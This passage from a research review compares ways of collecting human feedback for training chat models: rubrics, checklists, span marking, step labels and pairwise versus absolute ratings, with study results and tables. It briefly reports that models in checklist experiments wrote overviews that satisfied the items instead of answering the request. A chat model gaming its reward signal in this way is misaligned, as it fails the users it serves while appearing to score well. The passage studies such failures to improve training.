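The main experiments that train chat models on rubric scores also use an AI judge. They show whether such scores are a good training signal, and only indirectly whether people would produce better labels with a rubric in hand. Gunjal and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench (2025), a collection of 5,000 clinical conversations. Clinicians wrote some 48,000 criteria for HealthBench, or roughly ten per conversation, and an AI judge applies them. The researchers then tested the trained models on 1,000 other HealthBench conversations:

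| How the AI judge scored answers during training | Without a reference answer | With a reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score from 1 to 10 | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Overall score guided by an AI-written rubric | 32.0% | 35.9% |

In the second row, the model that wrote the rubric had the reference answer. A rubric alone and a reference answer alone each added about eight points, and the two together added twelve. Gunjal and colleagues call even their weakest rubric method significantly better than scoring against a reference, but the difference is 0.3 points. This suggests that showing human raters a trusted answer might help about as much as giving them a checklist. Rubrics written by clinicians produced a score of 34.8%, close to the score from AI-written rubrics.

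HealthBench is a set of rubrics, which favours models trained on rubrics. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models trained with rubrics on science prompts were up to 7% more accurate, in relative terms, than models trained on direct scores.

The weights mattered surprisingly little in training, given how much they matter in the dosing example, perhaps because few answers combine one crucial failure with several minor successes. Rubrics without importance labels gave 38.8%, rubrics with them gave 37.2%, and rubrics with only the essential items gave 34.9%. The best results overall came from a judge that read the whole rubric and then gave one score, rather than from adding up the items. That might not carry over to hurried people, who can skim the list and score their first impression. Using the same general criteria for every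 prompt did worse than writing a list for each prompt.

The researchers behind *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* used a larger AI judge, and added small programs to check items such as whether a text contains a required word. They let the weighted scores decide which of two answers was better, then trained a Qwen model on the resulting labels. Their comparison includes the same judge without a checklist and Skywork, a leading reward model:

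| Source of the labels | InFoBench | FollowBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (model before this training) | 78.1 | 71.4 | 33.5 |
| AI judge without a checklist | 76.1 | 70.3 | 28.8 |
| AI judge and programs with a checklist | 84.1 | 75.3 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model | 82.0 | 69.5 | 44.8 |

Checklists did best on InFoBench and FollowBench, which test whether a model meets detailed requirements, but the reward model was well ahead on AlpacaEval, which tests general requests. This makes sense if checklists mainly capture what a prompt spells out. Checklists were also poor at judging safety. On pairs with a known safer answer, checklist scores were higher for that answer 71.4% of the time, compared with 93.0% for Skywork. One likely reason is that a refusal scores badly on a checklist drawn from a harmful request, because it does nothing the prompt asked for.

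Rubrics can be used alongside other signals. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a 2026 survey of rubrics, reports later work that used automatic checks for questions with fixed answers and rubrics for open-ended ones. Using both worked better than using either alone.

### Missing criteria

A list can leave out what matters most. People tried to provoke any kind of harm from an early version of Sparrow, and at least 19 of the 566 conversations contained harms that no specific rule covered, such as dangerous information. That is about 3%, but training will push a chat model towards whatever the list fails to penalise. In early runs of the checklist experiments, models sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself, apparently because an overview could satisfy the items.

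The researchers responded by adding one item to every checklist, with the maximum weight, asking whether the response directly addressed the request in a suitable tone. Sparrow's general harm rule can similarly catch cases that later become specific rules. Both remedies bring back some of the vagueness the list was supposed to remove. This seems acceptable as long as the broad question supplements the narrow ones rather than overriding them.

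Developers can also revise a list after seeing it in use. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026) describes doing this for a checklist used to assess research papers, by comparing human and AI answers to each item, rewriting the troublesome items, and measuring agreement again. This can find ambiguous questions but not missing ones, because it relies on answers to questions already on the list.

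### The halo effect

Raters may also form an overall view first and fill in the items to match, which psychologists call the halo effect. A rater impressed by the fluent dosing answer may tick "gives the dose as 300 mg" after barely glancing at the number. This item has the largest category weight, so a false tick here distorts the score most, raising it from 0.50 to 0.79. Hosking and colleagues saw a similar effect when raters marked off-topic answers as less factual.

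The order of the questions may matter. InstructGPT's rating form put an overall score from 1 to 7 above the yes-or-no questions, which invites raters to justify a score they have already given. Yasunaga and colleagues asked about major errors in each answer, with a brief explanation, before asking which answer was better. Hosking and colleagues found that overall scores followed specific errors more closely after raters had gone through a list of them, which supports asking about specific items first, though it doesn't show that the ratings of those items were free of halo effects.

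Dividing the items among raters is a stronger protection. A rater who judges only the dose has no other items to mark consistently with that judgment, although fluent prose can still influence it. Glaese and colleagues limited each rater to five rules per conversation to avoid fatigue, which would also limit how many judgments one person's impression could affect. Dividing the items does require more people to read each conversation. Specific wording also helps, since "Does the answer say 300 mg?" leaves less room for a favourable impression than "Is the dose appropriate?" A developer can then test for the halo effect by planting fluent answers that fail exactly one item and counting how often raters notice.

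### Agreement on an incomplete rule

Most of the evidence from human raters is about how much they agree, but raters can also agree by following the same bad rule. For instance, they could consistently apply either of InstructGPT's two orders of priority, but where the two orders favour different answers, at most one can be right.

Supporters of rubrics can reply that agreement means more when an item has a checkable answer. If two raters independently confirm that an answer says 300 mg, the developer can verify that they are right. This defence works for doses, required words and steps in a proof, but much less well for "concise" or "appropriate in tone". It also covers only whether raters applied the rubric correctly. The person who wrote the rubric decides whether 300 mg is the right dose and whether it should outweigh everything else on the list. If either decision is wrong, raters who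 all follow the rubric can't reveal the mistake by disagreeing.

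## The case for marking errors in the text

In span feedback, raters mark stretches of an answer and usually give a reason for each mark. To mark an error, a rater has to find it in the text. With a checklist, a rater can tick "gives the dose as 300 mg" without looking at the dose, and so miss that the answer says 450 mg. Span feedback also lets raters mark faults that the checklist's writers did not anticipate.

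Supporters argue that marking errors just makes explicit what raters already do. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, a study of machine translation, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) hold that any overall score rests on errors the rater has noticed. If so, a rater who has to point to the errors can't rely as much on a general impression. But raters can still skim and mark nothing, and an unmarked text from a careless rater looks the same as one from a careful rater who found no errors.

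### Rewards at the place of the error

Ordinary RLHF gives each answer one score, at its last word. If the score is low, the chat model gets no indication of which sentence was at fault. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, used raters' marks to put the reward next to the error. Their raters read answers that a small model, T5-large, had written to factual questions, together with Wikipedia passages containing the relevant information. They looked for three types of error:

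| Type of error | Unit that gets its own reward | Agreement between two raters | Weight of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text | Sub-sentence (split at commas and semicolons) | 83% | 0.3 |
| False or unverifiable statement | Sentence | 92% | 0.5 |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 85% | 0.3 |

Two raters rarely marked exactly the same words, so the researchers used whole sentences and sub-sentences as units. The agreement figures aren't corrected for chance. Nearly half of the sub-sentences had an error of the first type, so raters marking at random at that rate would agree about 50% of the time. The 83% agreement therefore corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.66.

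Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each type of error. The first two models give +1 to a clean segment and −1 to a faulty one. The third gives the whole answer a score, which it learns from pairs of answers in the Bradley-Terry way. The reward for the token (word or piece of a word) at position t is then:

r(t) = Σₖ Σⱼ 1[t = Tₖⱼ] · wₖ · Rₖ(x, y, j) − β · ln(P(aₜ | sₜ) / P₀(aₜ | sₜ))

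Here x is the question, y is the answer, k is the type of error and j is the segment. Segment j ends at position Tₖⱼ, so the bracket is 1 there and 0 everywhere else. Rₖ is the reward model's output and wₖ is its weight. The last term is the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. It compares the probability P that the model now gives the token aₜ, after the preceding text sₜ, with the probability P₀ it gave before training.

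The researchers illustrate this with an answer to the question of whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The first sentence is false ("It takes longer for water to boil at high altitudes"), and the next, about the lower boiling temperature, is true. Each sentence gets 0.3 for relevance. For accuracy, the false sentence gets −0.5 and the true one gets 0.5. The answer gets another 0.3 at the end for completeness. An ordinary reward model might give the whole answer −0.35, which would also discourage the true sentence.

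Wu and colleagues tested the placement of rewards separately, using an automatic toxicity detector instead of raters. They trained one copy of GPT-2 with a single reward for the whole text, 1 minus its toxicity score. Another copy got a reward after each sentence, equal to the fall in toxicity that the sentence caused. These sentence rewards add up to the whole-text reward, apart from a constant, so the two copies were trained toward nearly the same goal and differed mainly in when they got the reward. They then sampled four outputs per prompt, took the highest toxicity score from each set of four, and averaged these scores across prompts. The average was 0.192 before training, 0.130 with one reward and 0.081 with sentence rewards. They tuned the training settings separately for each method, which may explain part of the gap. Still, this is good evidence that placing rewards where the problem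 occurs helps when the detector can locate it.

In the main experiment, human raters marked the spans of text that contained errors. The same group also compared pairs of answers for an ordinary reward model, and the researchers trained one chat model on each type of feedback. On 200 test questions, raters judged the span-based model's answers better overall on 61 (30.5%) and worse on 49 (24.5%), with ties on the rest. A gap at least this large would arise by chance about 30% of the time if the models were equally good. The span-based model's advantage in completeness, 39 wins to 19, is harder to attribute to chance. Raters also marked fewer false statements and less irrelevant text in its answers, but they looked for the same types of error that the training had targeted, which favours that model.

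The marks also seem to have been easier to learn from than overall preferences. The completeness model picked the more complete of two answers 70.9% of the time, while the ordinary reward model matched raters' overall preferences 57.2% of the time. Wu and colleagues infer that overall quality is a vaguer question. However, the completeness pairs came from a text-overlap calculation based on raters' corrections, and the results of such a calculation may be easier to predict than people's choices.

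Adding up rewards can also favor a long answer with a serious error over a short, correct one. With the weights in the table, a clean sentence without commas earns 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, while a relevant but false one loses only 0.2. If the fluent dosing answer has five such sentences and only the dose is wrong, it earns 4 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 3.0 before the completeness score. The plain answer, with its single correct sentence, earns 0.8. Correcting the dose would still raise the chat model's reward by 1.0, but adding another harmless sentence would raise it by 0.8.

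The relevance model seems to have limited how much longer answers became. When Wu and colleagues used all three reward models, answers grew only about 5% longer in training. Without the relevance model, answers became about 76% longer than with all three, because the chat model copied large parts of the passages. Without the factuality model, the chat model gave short, direct answers and made up facts.

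### Rewriting what raters disliked

A developer can also have a model rewrite the marked text and then train on the original and the rewrite as a pair. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) tried this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*. The model answered demanding questions about Yelp reviews, news articles, Wikipedia pages and research papers. Four raters highlighted what they liked and disliked in pairs of answers, ticked reasons such as "It's too wordy" or "It states something that's factually wrong", and then chose the answer they preferred. Marking added little time to an ordinary comparison (455 seconds per pair against 419).

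Raters marked an average of 4.7 disliked spans and 0.5 liked spans per response across the dataset's 277 responses. The spans averaged about 80 words, so raters were often highlighting something closer to a paragraph than a wrong word.

Llama then rewrote its own answer one disliked span at a time, from left to right, using the rater's reasons. If a rater disliked three spans, this produced three new versions. The researchers treated each version as better than the one before it, which gave 1,303 pairs. They trained the chat model on these pairs with methods that don't use a separate reward model.

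To compare the trained models, four people made 263 pairwise judgments of their answers to 40 new prompts. The researchers converted these judgments to Elo scores, a rating system familiar from chess:

| Training data | Elo score | 95% interval for the difference from the best model |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1383 | −305 to −71 |
| Final rewrites only, as examples to imitate | 1377 | −310 to −70 |
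| Ordinary pairs of answers ranked by a rater | 1465 | −247 to −4 |
| Original answer and a version with the first disliked span fixed | 1525 | −183 to +52 |
| Original answer and final rewrite | 1612 | −155 to +52 |
| Successive versions, reduced to 277 pairs | 1620 | −120 to +105 |
| Successive versions, all 1,303 pairs | 1634 | – |

The best model led the one trained on ordinary pairs by 169 Elo points. A lead of d points means an expected win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), which here is about 73%, with an interval of about 51% to 81%. The interval is wide because the 263 judgments were spread over 21 pairings of models, or only 12 or 13 for each. An AI judge made 2,898 comparisons and found a clearer lead of 253 points (1629 against 1376), with an interval of 207 to 291.

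The other rewriting methods weren't reliably worse than the best one. Using 277 successive pairs instead of 1,303 lowered performance by only 14 points, so the extra pairs from each response added little. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that marking even one span per response could work well.

### Marks or rewrites?

The experiment doesn't show that marking errors made raters read more carefully. The instructions told raters to mark both answers before choosing between them, so the ordinary preference labels probably came from the same close reading. The gap between 1465 and 1634 more likely comes from training on rewrites than from better judgments.

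It is also unclear how much the rewrites depended on the human marks, because CH-Wang and colleagues didn't test a version in which an AI model chose the spans. Llama might have done nearly as well if it had picked its own passages to improve.

An older experiment suggests that this is possible. In *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (Liu, Deb and colleagues, 2022), raters explained the factual errors in AI-written news summaries, wrote instructions for fixing them, and then corrected the summaries. The researchers trained models to reproduce the corrections with and without the explanations and instructions. On an automatic measure of factual consistency, the faulty summaries scored 0.70, rewrites made without this feedback scored 0.84, and rewrites made with all of it scored 0.91. So almost two-thirds of the improvement didn't require anyone to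 explain what was wrong with the particular summary. Both models had learned from human corrections, though, so this isn't evidence that people were unnecessary.

CH-Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on the final rewrites first, but skipped this stage for the model trained on ordinary pairs. Fine-tuning alone didn't improve the original model (1377 against 1383), so it probably doesn't explain the whole gap, but it may have made the later training more effective. The researchers also don't know whether the method would improve frontier models. Training on the successive versions with DPO, a common method, sometimes made the model's output degenerate badly.

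Raters agreed moderately on which answer was better (κ = 0.47), but hardly at all on exact spans and reasons. Some of this disagreement is to be expected because, as *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains, people marking spans have to decide both whether there is an error and where it begins and ends. They can agree that a sentence is bad and still highlight different words. CH-Wang and colleagues add that nobody asked raters to mark every fault, so a rater might well have accepted another rater's mark on something they had left unmarked. They treat the variation as information about the breadth of human preferences. This is plausible, but they didn't check it. A developer could easily do so by showing raters one another's marks and asking whether they agree.

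### Evidence from machine translation

Freitag and colleagues compared error marking with overall scores on translations from the 2020 WMT competition, which ranks machine translation systems. Professional translators highlighted up to five errors per segment and gave each one a category and a severity. A major error usually cost 5 points and a minor one 1 point, while a segment too garbled to analyse cost 25. The researchers also had crowdworkers and a separate group of professionals score the translations from 0 to 6 without marking anything. These are the ranks of four of the ten Chinese-to-English translations:

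| Source of the translation | WMT's original scores | Crowdworkers, scores only | Professionals, scores only | Professionals, marking errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human translator | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| VolcTrans | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| THUNLP | 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| DiDi NLP | 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

WMT had ranked only nine of the ten, so its scores put the human translator last. Professionals who marked errors put the same translator second, but the raters' expertise had changed along with the protocol. Professionals who only gave scores produced almost the same ranking as those who marked errors, so most of the change seems to come from who did the rating.

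In the English-to-German results, the less expert raters seem to have undervalued a human translation that was a deliberately free paraphrase. WMT's raters ranked it tenth and crowdworkers fifth, while both groups of professionals ranked it third. Freitag and colleagues think crowdworkers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check.

Marking may matter more for single passages than for rankings of whole systems. On individual segments, ratings from the two groups of professionals had a rank correlation of only about 0.5. Preference labels also concern individual answers, so the segment-level comparison is more relevant to them. But the researchers treated the error marks as their standard of quality, so the correlation can't show which group was more accurate. They also didn't have crowdworkers mark errors, so the study doesn't show whether marking helps people without professional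 training.

*Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing this. The researchers hired translators and bilingual speakers with no special training in classifying errors. These raters marked each error as minor or major and then scored the segment from 0 to 100. Their scores put 74 of 78 pairs of systems in the same order as an earlier expert campaign, which was the standard for comparison. This matched the result of a new group of trained error markers. Overall scores collected without marking did clearly worse, but they came from a separate campaign with different raters. WMT adopted the protocol in 2024, with professional translators marking the errors (*LLMs as Span Annotators*, 2025).

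When Kocmi and colleagues calculated scores from the marks alone instead of using the raters' overall scores, the correlation with expert scores on individual segments fell from 0.227 to 0.170 in one group of raters and from 0.250 to 0.236 in the other. Counting errors can mislead because raters may mark one mistake twice if it affects two words, and a longer text has room for more errors. A passage with two major errors scores −10, and the same passage printed twice scores −20 even though the translation is no worse. Marks may be more useful as preparation for an overall judgment than as a substitute for one.

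### Whether marking makes raters read

Kocmi and colleagues also tested whether raters noticed obvious errors. They replaced parts of some translations with random words, producing sentences such as "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense." The trained error markers marked the random words 76% of the time, and the less specialised raters marked them 56% of the time. Yet the less specialised raters scored the damaged version lower than the original 86% of the time, so many of them evidently noticed that something was wrong but didn't mark it.

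Missed errors are a problem for training on marks, because a missing mark usually counts as approval. Wu and colleagues, for example, labelled unmarked sentences "no error", unless the raters had already marked them as irrelevant. If raters leave a quarter of the false sentences unmarked, the factuality model learns to reward those sentences.

Raters also changed their minds about where the errors were. When Kocmi and colleagues had the trained markers repeat their work two months later, only 29.3% of errors overlapped with a mark from the other round. Because the same people marked both rounds, it is harder to attribute low agreement on spans to differences in taste. They were more consistent about which segments contained major errors, at about 82%, which supports the choice to label whole sentences instead of the exact words a rater highlighted.

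Teams also marked very different numbers of errors in the same translations. The new group of trained markers found 0.53 per segment, while experts in the earlier campaign had found 3.37. A developer who combines marks from two such teams could train a reward model to treat one team's good answers as bad.

An optional highlighter may do very little. In *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023) gave six trained raters a tool that highlighted a chosen word wherever it appeared in an article and its summaries. All six said it was useful, but one never used it and another selected 509 words. Average agreement (kappa) fell from 0.59 to 0.46. The tool may not have caused the drop, because the researchers had also changed the task from picking the best summary to ranking several. Agreement rose to 0.52 over the last 100 items, as the raters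 got used to the new interface.

### Labels for each step of a solution

Boundaries are less of a problem in mathematical solutions because they already come in steps. A rater judges whether each step is correct instead of choosing which words to highlight. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected such labels in 2023.

Step-level labels can catch errors that a check of the final answer misses. Suppose a model simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes and gets 1/4. The result is right, so a program that compares it with the answer key will accept the solution. A rater who labels the steps will reject the crossing-out, because cancelling matching digits gives the wrong result for almost any other fraction. Yasunaga and colleagues found that such cases can be common in exam and maths answers.

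A reward model trained on these labels can estimate the probability that each step is right. One way to score the whole solution is to multiply these probabilities. A solution with four steps at 0.98, 0.97, 0.30 and 0.95 scores 0.27, mostly because of the one doubtful step. This suits a proof, where a single invalid step can ruin the conclusion, and it would also suit the child's dose. But multiplying favours short solutions. Five steps at 0.97 each score 0.86, while ten score 0.74, even if the longer solution is just as sound and only shows more of the work. Adding up rewards for clean sentences favours longer solutions instead.

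Labelling steps also takes more skill than comparing the result with an answer key. A rater who can't follow a proof can't say where it goes wrong. Most chat answers don't divide into steps that are simply right or wrong, so the method doesn't extend easily to advice or essays.

### Faults with no place to mark

Raters can't highlight missing information. An answer about a medicine can leave out a dangerous interaction even if every sentence in it is correct. Omissions are also common. Wu and colleagues' raters judged 75% of the answers incomplete.

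To catch omissions, one study had raters mark the sentences in Wikipedia passages that the answer should have used. Kocmi and colleagues gave raters a tag for omitted text. Both methods work because raters can compare the output with a source. A rater judging medical advice in a chat usually has no such source, so to notice that the advice leaves out a drug interaction, they have to know about it already or look it up.

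Other faults belong to the answer as a whole. An answer might accurately describe five studies in which a treatment worked and ignore ten in which it failed. Or its premises may all be true but not support its conclusion. CH-Wang and colleagues let raters tick "too one-sided" as a reason for disliking a span, and also asked them about each response as a whole. But only the disliked spans led to rewrites, and fixing one passage at a time may not repair an argument that needs a different structure. The researchers worry that the intermediate versions could be inconsistent in style or purpose.

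Corrections can even create omissions, since the easiest way to fix a false statement is to delete it. In the experiment by Liu, Deb and colleagues, removing information was one of the two most common corrections, and the edited summaries were about 13% shorter than the originals. Their readers are less likely to be misled but may also learn less.

To rate completeness, Wu and colleagues went back to comparing whole answers. They cite earlier work that found people judge a whole text more reliably by comparing it with another than by classifying its errors.

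## Comparing two answers or scoring one: the case for each scale

Most preference datasets rely on the assumption that people are better at judging an answer when they compare it with another. In a pairwise comparison, a rater picks the better of two answers. In an absolute rating, the rater scores one answer on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 5. Each method records information that the other loses, and the two can rank the same answers differently.

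### What each scale records

The main advantage of comparison is that raters don't have to agree on what "4 out of 5" means. Suppose a lenient rater would give the plain dosing answer (300 mg, correct) a 5 and the fluent one (450 mg, wrong) a 4, while a strict rater would give them a 3 and a 2. Both think the plain answer is better. But if the lenient rater scores only the fluent answer and the strict rater scores only the plain one, the fluent answer wins 4 to 3. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, a study of how experts judge paintings, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) similarly point out that an average rating mixes differences in quality with differences in how people use the scale.

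Comparison can also detect differences too small to show up on a rating scale. The raters in *HelpSteer2-Preference* scored two answers on a five-point scale and then compared them. When both answers had the same helpfulness score, raters still showed a consistent preference for one of them in 45.5% of cases.

The advantage of absolute rating is clearest when both answers are bad. If two answers recommend unsafe doses of 450 mg and 600 mg, a comparison records only that the first is better. Low scores, such as 2 and 1, would also record that neither is safe to follow. A Bradley-Terry reward model can't learn from comparisons that both answers are bad, because it uses only the difference between their rewards.

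A reward model trained on ratings predicts scores with a fixed meaning, so a developer can use it to discard every answer below a chosen standard. The best comparison-trained model in *HelpSteer2-Preference* gave test answers rewards from −33.5 to about 2.7, which are meaningful only relative to the rewards of other answers to the same prompt. The number of pairs to compare also grows quickly, so five answers need five ratings but ten comparisons. Comparisons can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

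### Why viewing answers side by side can reverse a judgment

People sometimes rank the same options differently depending on how a researcher asks, which psychologists call a preference reversal. In experiments that Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published in 1971, people chose between a gamble with a good chance of a small prize and one with a small chance of a large prize. They also named the lowest price at which they would sell each gamble. Many chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one. The usual explanation is that the size of the prize matters more to people when they have to answer in money.

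Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, studied reversals that occur even when the form of the answer stays the same. He asked 112 students how much they would pay a programmer to work in a computer language called KY. Some students saw two candidates side by side, and others saw only one. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, give the average salaries:

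| Candidate | KY programs written | Grade average (out of 5) | Salary when seen side by side | Salary when seen alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More experienced | 70 | 3.0 | $33,200 | $26,800 |
| Better grades | 10 | 4.9 | $31,200 | $32,700 |

The $2,000 gap in the side-by-side condition could be due to chance (p = 0.1), but the reversal between conditions is highly significant. Hsee explains it by how easily people can judge each attribute on its own. The students knew that 4.9 was a good grade average, but had little idea whether 70 programs was a lot until they saw the other candidate's 10. According to the evaluability hypothesis, when people see the options together, attributes that are hard to judge alone count for more and those that are easy to judge alone count for less.

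In Hsee (1998), people who saw only one set of dinnerware valued 24 intact pieces more highly than a set with the same 24 pieces, seven more intact ones and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets valued the larger one more highly. A rater scoring a chat answer alone might similarly mark it down for an obvious typo without noticing how much more it covers than a typical answer.

The evaluability hypothesis favours comparison as a remedy for hasty judgments, because fluency is easy to judge in a single answer and completeness is hard. If one answer says when to call a doctor, a rater can immediately see that the other doesn't. Hsee and colleagues also argue that people can judge an unfamiliar number better once they know the average, or the best and worst possible values. Example answers for each score could improve absolute ratings in the same way.

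However, the hypothesis assumes that people know which direction is better. More programming experience is better than less, but a rater can't tell whether 450 mg is better than 300 mg without knowing the right dose. A rater who sees both answers can tell that at least one is wrong, but not which one.

The extra context in a side-by-side judgment also doesn't necessarily make it better. Conversable Economist's *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* (2018) reports that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein strongly rejects the inference that it does. A chat user normally sees one answer, so raters who see two may give weight to a difference in style that the user would never notice. *General Evaluability Theory*, a later extension of Hsee's idea, covers cases in which people mispredict how sensitive others will be to such differences. This objection is weaker for factual errors, since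 a wrong dose harms a child whether or not the parent notices it.

Replacing ratings with comparisons usually changes both how raters answer and what they see, and the second change may matter more. In the gambling experiments of *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?*, people favoured the riskier gambles when they saw each one separately, whether they were choosing or naming a price.

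### How often ratings and comparisons conflict

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, measured how often the two scales conflict for chat answers. They took 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small model of the time. Thirteen crowdworkers scored the answers one at a time from 1 to 7, and another thirteen compared them in pairs and could call them equal. The researchers combined the judgments of three raters for each item. They then turned the scores into preferences and checked whether these matched the direct comparisons:

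C(x, y₁, y₂) = 1 if r(x, y₁, y₂) = h(a(x, y₁), a(x, y₂)), and 0 otherwise

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the answers, and a is the score of a single answer. The function h turns two scores into "response 1", "response 2" or "equal", and r is the verdict from the direct comparison. The consistency rate is the average of C over all pairs.

| Result from the scores | Compared as equal | Preferred response 1 | Preferred response 2 |
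|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Response 1 scored higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Response 2 scored higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The diagonal adds up to 40.6%, so the scales conflicted on 59.4% of pairs. Only 14.2% of pairs were outright reversals, in which each scale favoured a different answer. In the other conflicts, one scale produced a tie and the other didn't. But a consistency of 40.6% is only a little better than the 33% that chance would produce with the same row and column totals.

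Some of this conflict is probably ordinary disagreement between people, because different raters used each scale. When Bansal and colleagues measured agreement among raters making comparisons, they gave half a point if only one of two labels was "equal". By this measure, agreement between one rater and the majority of three others was 62.7%. Scoring the table the same way gives 63.1%, so disagreement between the two scales was about as high as disagreement between raters using one scale. But the table compares two panels of three, which should agree more closely than a panel and a single person, so the scale probably accounts for some of the conflict.

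The researchers also collected scores from 1 to 7 with both answers in view. These conflicted with the scores for answers seen alone on 58% of pairs, even though the scale was the same. This fits the idea that viewing the answers together changes the judgment. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had also repeated the solo ratings to see how often the two rounds conflicted.

The choice of scale also affected which trained model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. For each of 553 new prompts, Alpaca wrote 64 answers and each reward model picked its favourite. People then judged the picks against answers from an older OpenAI model, DaVinci-003. The table shows how much each reward model raised Alpaca's win rate:

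| How people judged the picks | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | +5.3 points | +11.2 points |
| Ratings | +5.0 points | +4.3 points |

Bansal and colleagues conclude that each way of judging favours the model trained in the same way, but their evidence is stronger for comparisons than for ratings. Answers picked by the comparison-trained model did much better when people compared answers, while ratings favoured the other model's picks by only 0.7 points. The experiment can't show whether comparisons revealed a real improvement that ratings were too coarse to detect, or favoured something that matters only when two answers are side by side.

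### Using "slightly better" and "much better"

A graded preference records how much better one answer is, which recovers some of the information that a plain comparison loses. *HelpSteer2-Preference* used three grades, "slightly better", "better" and "much better", and tested two ways to train a reward model on them. Let Δ be the reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, and let m be 1, 2 or 3 depending on the grade:

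- Regular loss: −ln σ(Δ)
- Margin loss: −ln σ(Δ − m)
- Scaled loss: −m · ln σ(Δ)

The regular loss does not use the grade. The margin loss, which Meta introduced with its Llama 2 model in 2023, pushes the two rewards further apart when the preference is stronger. The scaled loss has the same effect as including a "much better" pair three times in the training data.

| Rater's verdict | Current reward gap (Δ) | Regular loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss |
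|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better (m = 1) | 1 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Much better (m = 3) | 1 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| Much better (m = 3) | 5 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

The margin loss is based on the assumption that a "much better" answer should score about three reward points higher. Rewards have no natural unit, so this number is somewhat arbitrary. The scaled loss doesn't require that assumption, but it still gives a "much better" verdict three times the weight.

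Either method can make a shared error worse if raters feel most strongly about superficial differences. Suppose 60% of raters think the plain dosing answer is slightly better and 40% think the fluent one is much better. A model trained on the individual verdicts with a regular loss learns a gap of 0.41 in favour of the plain answer. The scaled loss gives the plain answer's side a weight of 0.6 and the fluent answer's side 1.2, so the model learns a gap of 0.69 in favour of the fluent answer.

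Ties raise a similar problem. A standard Bradley-Terry loss can't use them, so Bansal and colleagues dropped equal pairs before training. *HelpSteer2-Preference* didn't let raters call two answers equally good, because its designers wanted raters to look closely instead of avoiding a choice. Even so, raters' preferences averaged out to about zero on 22% of pairs, and the researchers dropped those too. A forced choice may encourage closer reading, but when two answers are equally good in substance, raters can only choose between them on style. Developers can keep ties by using a model that includes them, such as the Davidson extension of Bradley-Terry that Zhao and colleagues used for paintings.

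### Reward models trained on matched data

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, raters saw both answers while scoring each one and while comparing them, so the results show the effect of changing the form of the judgment without changing what raters see. The difference in helpfulness scores correlated with the graded preference at 0.90, a far closer match than *Peering Through Preferences* found between its scales. But raters gave the scores first and may have chosen preferences that were consistent with them.

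The researchers trained reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which the model has to give the better of two answers a higher reward. A model trained only on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0. These are the scores of the models trained on preferences, either from scratch or starting from the ratings model:

| Loss used for the preferences | Preferences only | Ratings, then preferences |
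|---|---|---|
| Regular | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The best model trained on preferences alone scored 0.3 points below the ratings model. With about 3,000 test items, each score has a sampling error of roughly half a point, so neither type of data was clearly better. Preference models scored lower when the loss ignored how strong each preference was, which suggests that ratings may look better than comparisons partly because ordinary comparisons leave out this information.

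Combining the two raised the score to 93.7. Extrapolating the change from the ratings model to the combined one raised it to 94.1, the highest score on the RewardBench leaderboard in October 2024. The gain from combining them is small, but extra training alone probably doesn't explain it, because the regular and margin losses didn't improve on the ratings model. The choice of loss hardly affected chat models trained directly on the preferences, which scored between 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena Hard, a benchmark of user requests.

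### Which scale is more reliable

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had the same people use both scales. Thirty-three students on a graduate computer science course judged 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's data, with two students judging each pair. They scored each answer on its own from 1 to 5 and compared the two answers at a different time.

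Agreement (weighted kappa) was 0.48 for the scores and 0.43 for the graded preferences. The first figure measures agreement about single answers, and the second measures agreement about the difference between two. When the researchers used the scores to work out which answer each student preferred, agreement was about the same for both scales. The researchers found no evidence that preference data are of higher quality than scores.

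Zhao and colleagues found a clear advantage for comparison. Fifteen experts, five for each of three categories, judged 150 Chinese paintings on qualities such as composition and brush technique. They scored every painting from 1 to 5 and also compared 612 pairs in each category. The table sets the two studies side by side:

| Study and measure | Comparisons | Ratings |
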